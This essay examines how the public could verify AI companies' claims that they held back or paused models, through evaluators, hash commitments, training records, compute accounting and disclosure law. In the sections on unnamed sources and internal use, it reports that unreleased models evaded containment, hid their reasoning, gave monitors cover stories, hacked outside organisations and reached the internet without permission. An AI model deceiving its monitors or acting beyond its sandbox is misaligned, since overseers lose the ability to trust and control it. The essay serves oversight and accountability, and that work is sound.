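| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal report | It could veto publication or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions |
| Review of the automated research section, 5 November | A private version of the report and other private data | It could remove private information, but METR could disclose that it had | METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |
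| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Extensive private data | The same | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto weakens a review even if the company never uses it, because readers would not see a review that the company had blocked. The November terms were better, and under them METR published its doubts about Anthropic's claim that its models had not reached the threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress through automation. Anthropic had made that claim with less confidence than before. METR's ability to publish its disagreement is good evidence that Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions.

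Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic told METR that the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defended this general approach. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, so it would give evaluators deep access and let them report their conclusions. But METR reviewed how dangerous the models were, not why Anthropic had decided against selling one of them.

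Politicians have had less success getting information. In August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic about several security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), he complained that the company had not released the logs he wanted and had not fully answered most of his questions. One of these was how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside the restricted computer environment meant to contain it.

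### More than two dozen unnamed sources

In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or invented a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

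An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson disputed what the sources had said.

The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the 25 sources are. Suppose each account is 1.5 times as likely if the fear is widespread among staff as if it is not. Twenty-five independent accounts would then multiply the odds that it is widespread by about 25,000. If all 25 people had taken their view from one colleague, their accounts together would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The true figure must be in between, but readers cannot estimate it without knowing who the sources are, which company they work for or whether they have used the models themselves.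 A reporter who knows their names can at least check that they are in a position to know.

The sources may also share a wish to slow AI development, which would give them a reason to tell reporters that the models are frightening. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The sources' financial interests are less clear, because many employees own shares, which could lose value if products are delayed or gain value if investors conclude that the company has something extraordinary.

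Employees are well placed to report what their colleagues believe, but they know less about why executives made a particular decision. The sources offer little evidence that executives held the models back for safety. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources' statement that both companies had struggled to make the models safe enough for release is the closest the article comes to corroboration, because it suggests that the companies would have liked to release them.

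This is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Model 2 as a routine experiment. Both accounts may be true if they refer to different models.

### Proofs from models nobody else can use

There is much better evidence of what these models can do than of why the companies have kept them internal, because both companies have published some of the models' output.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

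Proofs are unusually good traces because they are hard to find but much easier to check. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of OpenAI's papers, roughly 325, came with code for a proof checker. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the problem they wanted solved, but they don't have to trust the company or understand how its model works.

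Conversations would have been weaker evidence than solutions to famous open problems. If Anthropic had published a fluent chat with Claude in the summer of 2022, a sceptic could have suspected that an employee had written or polished it. It is hard to believe that someone at the company solved a famous open problem and let a model be credited, and absurd to believe this of hundreds of problems. The date a solution was posted also proves that the model existed by then, and there is no such evidence for the first Claude.

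A proof shows the least a model can do, but not how reliably it can do it. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Anyone can check the successes, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the number of attempts and the amount of human help. If the company had tried 40,000 problems, the same results would mean a success rate below 1%.

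Like AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the proofs are evidence of what a model can do, but not of why it is unreleased. Publishing celebrated proofs does make it easier for a company to withhold a model, because the company gets some of the prestige of a launch without releasing it.

### Cryptographic weaknesses that the companies kept secret

On 5 December, two months after OpenAI's manuscripts, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check the findings. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public.

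The US government had already made statements about the discoveries on 2 December that were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

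Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, provided more useful corroboration. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's December article *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat.

A trusted body can vouch for a secret in this way if it has the expertise to check it, would suffer if it were wrong, and publishes a conclusion precise enough to be proved false. Sometimes it can do so without learning the method. Suppose a laboratory tells an agency that it can read messages protected by a certain code. The agency encrypts a random 128-bit number and asks the laboratory to decrypt it. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so a correct answer would show that the attack works. If the weakness reduces the computation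 an attack needs, but not enough to make the attack practical, this test cannot be done with full-length keys. The agency would then have to test shortened keys or have its experts read the mathematics.

The British confirmation is not fully independent, because the agency relied on a briefing from a close ally. But the agency has no shares in either company, and endorsing a false discovery would damage its reputation among the banks and government departments it advises. Its confirmation makes it very likely that the finding is real, but does not establish that an AI model made the discovery, that the company would otherwise have released that model, or that the company has withheld it because of the danger.

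In this case, the companies say they held back knowledge. Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic therefore published methods that endangered nobody and withheld those that affected working systems, as a company worried about harm would do.

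But the companies also wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Officials may have asked for silence, or made clear that they expected it, which would make the secrecy weaker evidence of the companies' own caution.

Both companies also said they would finish moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027, instead of taking several more years. This is better evidence than the statement itself, because the work is expensive and outsiders can observe part of it. Anyone who connects to a company's website can check which encryption methods the site accepts. If the companies meet the deadline, that will be good evidence that they believed their own warning.

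### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI has also said that it temporarily stopped developing some models, which is a stronger restraint than not selling them. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' August article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

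The reason for the September pause is more credible than most because it cites a specific failure that OpenAI would have preferred not to have. OpenAI had also recently seen what such a failure could lead to. In July its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But a company might also stop work after a security failure to limit its legal liability or repair a broken system.

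Outsiders could see little evidence of the pauses. The public could use the same OpenAI products throughout. Employees who run the training jobs would have noticed, and data centre operators might have too. Electricity use would not reliably reveal a pause, because OpenAI could have moved idle chips to serving customers or to smaller experiments.

The extent of a pause also depends on its wording. A pause on "some" reinforcement learning could cover most of it or very little. The September pause was broader, but pausing training and evaluation does not necessarily stop staff from using existing models. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematical manuscripts five days after the pause ended. Its model may have written them before 20 September. It may also have worked on them during the pause without breaking the pause's terms, if solving mathematics problems counted as neither training nor evaluation.

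The records of the software that assigns jobs to chips would be better evidence. They should show no large training runs on the affected models between the two dates. Developers also regularly save copies of a model while training it, so the dates of the saved copies should have a gap of about 11 days. An outsider would need to see the records for all of the company's large clusters, because a run that stopped on one could have moved to another.

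The same records would help to show what the pause cost. As a hypothetical example, if the pause left 100,000 chips idle and each was worth $2 an hour, 11 days would cost about $53 million. If OpenAI used the chips for something else, the cost might be close to zero. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of its cost.

OpenAI says that it has since removed live internet access from its most advanced training, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An invited tester could time the halt, so that claim is easier to confirm than the earlier pause.

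### Using a withheld model to build the next one

The pauses matter because a company can use an unreleased model to develop stronger ones. Anthropic has not offered Model 2 to the public, but its staff use it to write code and generate training data. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking abilities of its model Astra to trusted testers. That too limited who could use a finished model. People who worry mainly about where AI development is heading may reasonably doubt that such limits count as restraint.

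A company could withhold a model from the public while using it to develop the next one faster. Suppose the withheld model makes the company's research 50% faster. In six months of private use, the company would make as much progress as it previously made in nine. The public would see a six-month delay, but the next, more dangerous model would arrive three months early. Anthropic says AI has sped up its own research considerably but has not doubled the pace.

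Using a model internally also makes withholding it cheaper. If chips are scarce, the company can run experiments on those that would have served customers, and the value of that work offsets some of the lost revenue. In an extreme case, a company would earn more in the long run by keeping its best model to itself, and a careless company would then withhold it as readily as a careful one. This problem hardly arose with GPT-2, because it could not help anyone build its successor.

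An unreleased model can still harm people outside the company. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real organisations during internal tests, and at least one of the three was unreleased. According to Mowshowitz, models in those tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

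Parts of this objection have good replies. A model that only employees can use is out of reach of most criminals, who could misuse a public one within hours. A company can also monitor its own staff's use of a model more closely than that of millions of customers. A public release can speed up the whole industry, as ChatGPT's did, whereas a private model mostly speeds up its owner. Whether withholding slows AI development overall depends on which of these two effects is larger, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to work that out.

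The companies largely accept the objection. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, adding that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic now reviews models before its staff use them widely, and it first tried Model 2 in a few places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed this but pointed out that the review was much shorter than the one before a public release, consisted mainly of discussions among senior people, and relied mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model. OpenAI says it now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

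Anthropic also gave one example of restraint in development. It told Mills that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to improve security. Such a delay answers the objection more directly than any decision about who may buy a model. But the company did not say which model or how long the delay lasted, so even a former employee would struggle to contradict the claim.

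## Methods and laws that could make restraint checkable

Anthropic could have made the delay to its pretraining run checkable with almost no effort. Before the delay began, it could have written down which model it was delaying and why, then published a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code that would let outsiders later check that the text hadn't changed without revealing it at the time. Most of the cases lack a record that was made before anyone knew how the decision would turn out and that the company can no longer alter. Several methods can produce such records, but each confirms only part of a restraint claim, and most require the developer to prepare in advance.

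### Fixing a file's date with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The standard function SHA3-512 always produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code.

Suppose a laboratory decides in March to withhold a model and wants to be able to prove this later.

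1. It collects the model's weights, the test results and the memo that records the decision.
2. It adds a long, secret random number to each file. Without this step, an outsider could guess the wording of a short memo, hash the guess and see whether the codes matched.
3. It hashes each file separately, then hashes the three resulting codes together to get a single one.
4. It publishes the final code and gets an independent party to date it. A timestamping service can digitally sign the code together with the date, or the laboratory can print the code in a newspaper.
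5. Years later, it publishes the memo, the memo's random number and the codes of the other two files. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the code from March.

The laboratory hashes the files separately so that it can reveal the memo without the weights. If it hashed them together, it would have to release the weights to prove that it had withheld the model. An auditor can check the weights on the laboratory's own computers.

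If the codes match, the memo existed in March, because a laboratory that wrote it later would need about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts to find a version that matched the code it had already published.

The match does not show that the memo was honest. Executives who expected to publish it could have cited danger when the real problem was a lack of chips. The laboratory could also have written several memos recording different decisions, such as withholding the model for safety, dropping it as too weak, or launching it after finding no danger. It could then have published a code for each and later revealed whichever memo looked best. Because the codes look like random characters, outsiders could not tell that the other memos contradicted the one they were shown.

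A public register makes this trick harder if the laboratory announces in advance that it will use no other register and will open every entry by a fixed date. Any entry still closed after that date counts against the laboratory. The laboratory could still keep a second, anonymous register elsewhere, but it would have to explain that register if it used it.

Anthropic keeps a similar register for software flaws. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability and raises governance* reports that Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to undisclosed flaws when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were then still unpatched. By 2 November Anthropic listed 7,349 commitments, each a SHA-3-512 hash of the details of one finding. It adds a flaw's severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the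 project only when the agreed period of secrecy ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, so readers can count the commitments whose details it has not published.

The dates are the weak point, because Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date when somebody else saved a copy of the page. This matters less for software flaws, because the maintainers who receive the reports are independent witnesses, whereas a memo about whether to release a model has no such recipient.

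The register does not cover decisions about releasing models. When Anthropic decided to keep Model 2 internal, it could have added a hash of its reasons. It can no longer do the same for the first Claude, because a hash published today cannot show what a file contained in 2022.

Commitments also depend on cryptography, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in algorithms they did not name. A careful laboratory would publish hashes from two unrelated hash functions, so that a break in one would not invalidate the proof. It would also publish the hashes in print, such as in a newspaper, because someone who can forge a timestamping service's signature can backdate a file but cannot alter copies already printed.

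### Records and proofs of training

A hash does not show how a file was made, so a laboratory could hash a huge file of random numbers and call it a model. To show that the file came from a training run, the laboratory needs records of the run.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to check large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a full record of each run, including its settings, its data in the order used, and regular copies of the weights. Inspectors would pick some chips, and the developer would have to match every snapshot from them to a declared run. A program would then check the record on a computer cluster without revealing the weights, data or settings to the inspectors, who would receive only hashes of them.

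Inspectors can catch a large undeclared run by checking a sample of chips. If a developer uses 10% of its chips for the run and inspectors examine 50 at random, the chance that they miss every chip used for the run is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the run uses only 1% of the chips, that chance rises to about 60%. Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply of chips, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about.

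A developer might invent a record of a training run that never took place, or omit part of the training data from the record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to catch this. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices made during training, so that it cannot search for choices that make a false record fit. Another method relies on models temporarily memorising what they have just seen. A copy of the model saved just after it trained on a batch of text should predict that text unusually well, so a checker can test whether the model saw the batch when the record says it did. In experiments, the methods caught every attack known from research on an earlier type of training proof, though a developer with a lot at stake might invent a new one.

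A verified training record would show that a model existed and how much computing went into it. The training data could also indicate the developer's plans, since a developer that trained a model on thousands of customer service conversations probably meant to sell it. But the record would not show why the developer then held the model back. It also would not prove when the model was trained, because a developer could train a model with an older design today and claim it dates from 2022. To prove the date, the developer would need to have published a timestamped hash of the model's early copies at the time.

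Researchers would like to replace inspectors with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model on certain data without showing anyone the model or the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, says this work is only beginning to move into formal definitions and prototypes. In one system, ZkAudit, the developer first proves that the weights it has committed to were trained on a committed dataset. Auditors can later ask it to prove further facts about either. Another system produces proofs for decision trees, which are far simpler than a chatbot.

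Other researchers have worked on proving which model produced a given answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which a developer commits to a model's weights and to the intermediate values calculated in producing an answer. A verifier picks a random path back through the network, from the answer to the input, and checks that each value on it follows from the ones before. If one path in a hundred contains a false calculation, checking 300 random paths would miss it about 5% of the time, and checking 1,000 would almost never miss it.

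With such a proof, OpenAI could have shown that the 722 manuscripts it posted in October 2026 were written by a model it had committed to earlier, but not how many other problems that model had failed to solve.

### Proving that no training took place

A company that says it paused, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, has to prove that no run took place. It can do that only by accounting for nearly all its chips, whereas one complete record is enough to prove that a run did take place.

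*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts an approach it calls compute accounting. The developer declares what it used its chips for, and inspectors check that permitted activities account for all large-scale use. The framework tracks chips instead of electricity, which has too many other uses, or stored data, which takes up too little space to find.

An example shows how complete a company's records of chip use must be to rule out a hidden training run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and says that it trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the past year. A run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours, and the company's chips can supply 876 million chip-hours a year. If the records account for 95% of those hours, the remaining 44 million are too few for the run, but if they account for only 90%, the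 remaining 88 million are enough.

The company could get around the accounts by renting chips under another name or by describing training as serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers that a program then scores. This can look like answering customers to an observer who sees only the chips' workload, so the inspectors would have to check where a sample of the answers went.

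*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats locating the chips as a separate task from checking that known chips are not running a large training job. Both frameworks are mainly for governments that distrust each other. A single company could adopt a simpler version by opening its job records to an auditor, but the auditor would have to rely on the company to disclose whether it had other chips.

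### Giving outsiders confidential access

Outsiders can also inspect a model that its developer withholds from the public. The British AI Security Institute did this with Mythos Preview and confirmed its hacking skills. But a tester who receives only the model can't learn how executives decided not to sell it.

Testers who arrive just before a launch may also never see a model that is never launched. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst safety risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the model is final, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models and wants to do this work itself, therefore recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees.

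In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools that its own risk team uses, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories, including customer data, details of its models' design and confidential communications with lawyers. METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

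People with this access could check far more of a restraint claim than any mathematical method can. They could read old messages, ask engineers whether a launch date had been set, and compare the public reason with the one given in meetings. METR has already seen some of the necessary records. For its study of research speed, it received figures on training compute, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

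The same project showed why private documents matter. Anthropic's public risk report said in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. The public sentence hid how close the estimate was to the threshold, though it was not false. A public explanation for withholding a model could mislead in the same way, and only someone who had read the private version would notice.

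METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, so it would confirm a restraint claim only if it or Anthropic chose to include the question. A company could also keep its reasons from evaluators by discussing a release in person, or by having lawyers lead the discussion and then claiming the messages are privileged.

A more basic objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic and too weak to check it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners stationed in large banks, but METR relies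 on an agreement rather than the legal powers that bank examiners have.

The terms announced a month later address part of this criticism, since METR can publish against Anthropic's wishes. Anthropic would also attract attention if it withdrew access after an unwelcome finding. But METR's staff may be reluctant to offend a company whose cooperation they need, and readers cannot tell which questions went unasked. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game its review.

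*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law. Its outline for legislation also includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June, included a way to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. According to The Decoder, a system of ratings and assignments would match evaluators to developers, and evaluators could have no financial ties to the companies they examined.

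Amodei also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If that became law, evaluators could confirm that a company had waited, but the wait would no longer be evidence of the company's own caution. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 wasn't evidence of its own caution either, because it was carried out under a government order.

### Publishing decisions after a fixed delay

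A company could also record its decisions now and publish them later. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, releases transcripts of its interest rate meetings after about five years. An AI developer could give a trustee the minutes of its meetings about whether to release a model, with instructions to publish them on a fixed date even if the company objected. By then the technical details would probably be too old to help a competitor.

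Minutes published after a delay could provide evidence of why the company held the model back and what it would otherwise have released, which hashes and computing records cannot. They would be most convincing if they included disagreements and embarrassing commercial arguments. But executives who know that the public will read the minutes may decide privately and then hold a meeting for the record. To make this harder, the company could include the messages and draft launch plans that led to the meeting, and publish a hash of the whole collection immediately.

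A more radical idea is to record everything that happens inside a laboratory and publish it ten years later. The main difficulty is that courts could demand the recordings much sooner. For the same reason, a company's lawyers would probably object even to detailed minutes. The delay is also too long for many purposes. Even if a developer withheld a model in 2026 and opened its files after only five years, historians could learn whether it had told the truth, but that would be too late for regulators, who need to know while the model still matters.

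### Reports that developers owe to governments

The main laws on advanced AI do not require a developer to explain why it did not release a model, but some of the reports they require could expose a false explanation.

| Law | Companies covered | What it requires | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
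| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same thresholds | Rules modelled on California's, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Presumed to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | A safety report when the model goes on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

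California's SB 53 comes closest to covering withheld models. It requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may therefore know about dangerous models that nobody else outside the company has heard of.

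Under SB 53, the public gets a report when a developer "deploys" a new model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for use. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations would meet that definition, but its own staff's use of Model 2 would not. The public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic voluntarily publishes regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes making such reports compulsory and says this would go further than the laws in California and New York, which require safety frameworks and system cards.

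SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. California's attorney general might have a case against a company that said it withheld a model because the model could help terrorists build a weapon, if the company's files showed that the real reason was a shortage of chips. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it probably wouldn't cover a false explanation for withholding a voice-cloning tool. The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect a company that was sincerely too cautious, as OpenAI may have been with GPT-2.

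The penalty is very small for the largest developers. A $1 million fine would be less than a millionth of the value of Anthropic's shares after their first day of trading. Bad publicity would matter more. The attorney general's access to documents might also matter more, because a developer that removes passages from a report required by SB 53 must keep the full version for five years.

Employees may be the people most likely to know that a claim of restraint is false. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from being punished by developers for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. The law does not protect them if they go to a newspaper, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he revealed the test of GPT-4 in India. It also would not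 clearly cover a finance manager who knew that the chip budget was the real reason for a "safety" delay.

The EU rules apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market. The introduction to the AI Act says that a developer's obligations should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model like Model 2 qualifies for this exemption, since it was mainly used to write software and generate data for models that Anthropic sells. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers, including for giving misleading answers to its questions. Developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office,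 and the public receives at most a summary.

### Statements to investors

The law on selling shares is a stronger threat. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, one that would matter to a reasonable investor. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

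A false motive alone might not be enough for such a claim. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a merger case under a different securities rule, the US Supreme Court held that shareholders can sue over false statements of directors' reasons, but only if the statements also mislead them about the underlying facts. Suppose a company tells investors that it withheld a model for safety when it actually lacked the computing power to run it. A court might give little weight to the false motive itself, but the explanation would also hide a shortage that investors would want to know about.

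A prospectus is most useful when it contains specific claims about the past. If a company writes that it had a working chatbot in August 2022 and cancelled a planned launch, documents can prove it wrong. But buyers can sue over a false claim only within three years of the offering.

The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a company to support a claim in its filing. It normally publishes this correspondence some weeks after its review, though companies can ask to keep parts confidential. Readers can then see whether officials questioned a restraint claim, but usually not the internal documents behind the company's answer. Congress could subpoena those documents, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that it subpoena the full METR study.

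### What it costs to prove restraint

The main drawback of confidential access is secrecy. In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR found some of the removed evidence hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect. Earlier in the year, four of the five redactions in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) were labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect its training methods and still benefit if the same redactions hide something embarrassing.

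Every additional person with access is also a security risk. A small group gained access to Mythos Preview partly through a contractor, and evaluators would have far more access than a password to one model provides. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes a leak less likely, but few colleagues can then spot a mistake in the researchers' work.

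Developers that try to prove their restraint to each other may also risk breaking competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and people harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. A company can usually delay a product on its own, but if it shares launch dates and computing plans with a competitor so that both can confirm the delay, the exchange may look like evidence of a cartel. An independent evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping each company's records separate and publishing only whether each one did what it had announced, though using an evaluator would not make an illegal agreement legal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that one organisation can work with several competitors, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

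Proving that a developer held back a model can also undo the benefit, because rivals may respond by releasing their own models sooner. OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, and a verified announcement would alarm rivals more than a rumour.

Hash commitments can largely avoid this problem if their timing reveals nothing. If a company publishes a code only when it withholds something, competitors will notice each new entry. It could instead publish one on the first day of every month. In most months the hidden file might record that the company had not decided to withhold a model, and in others it might contain the memo and test results. Competitors would see a 128-character code either way, and the company would open all the files on the same schedule.
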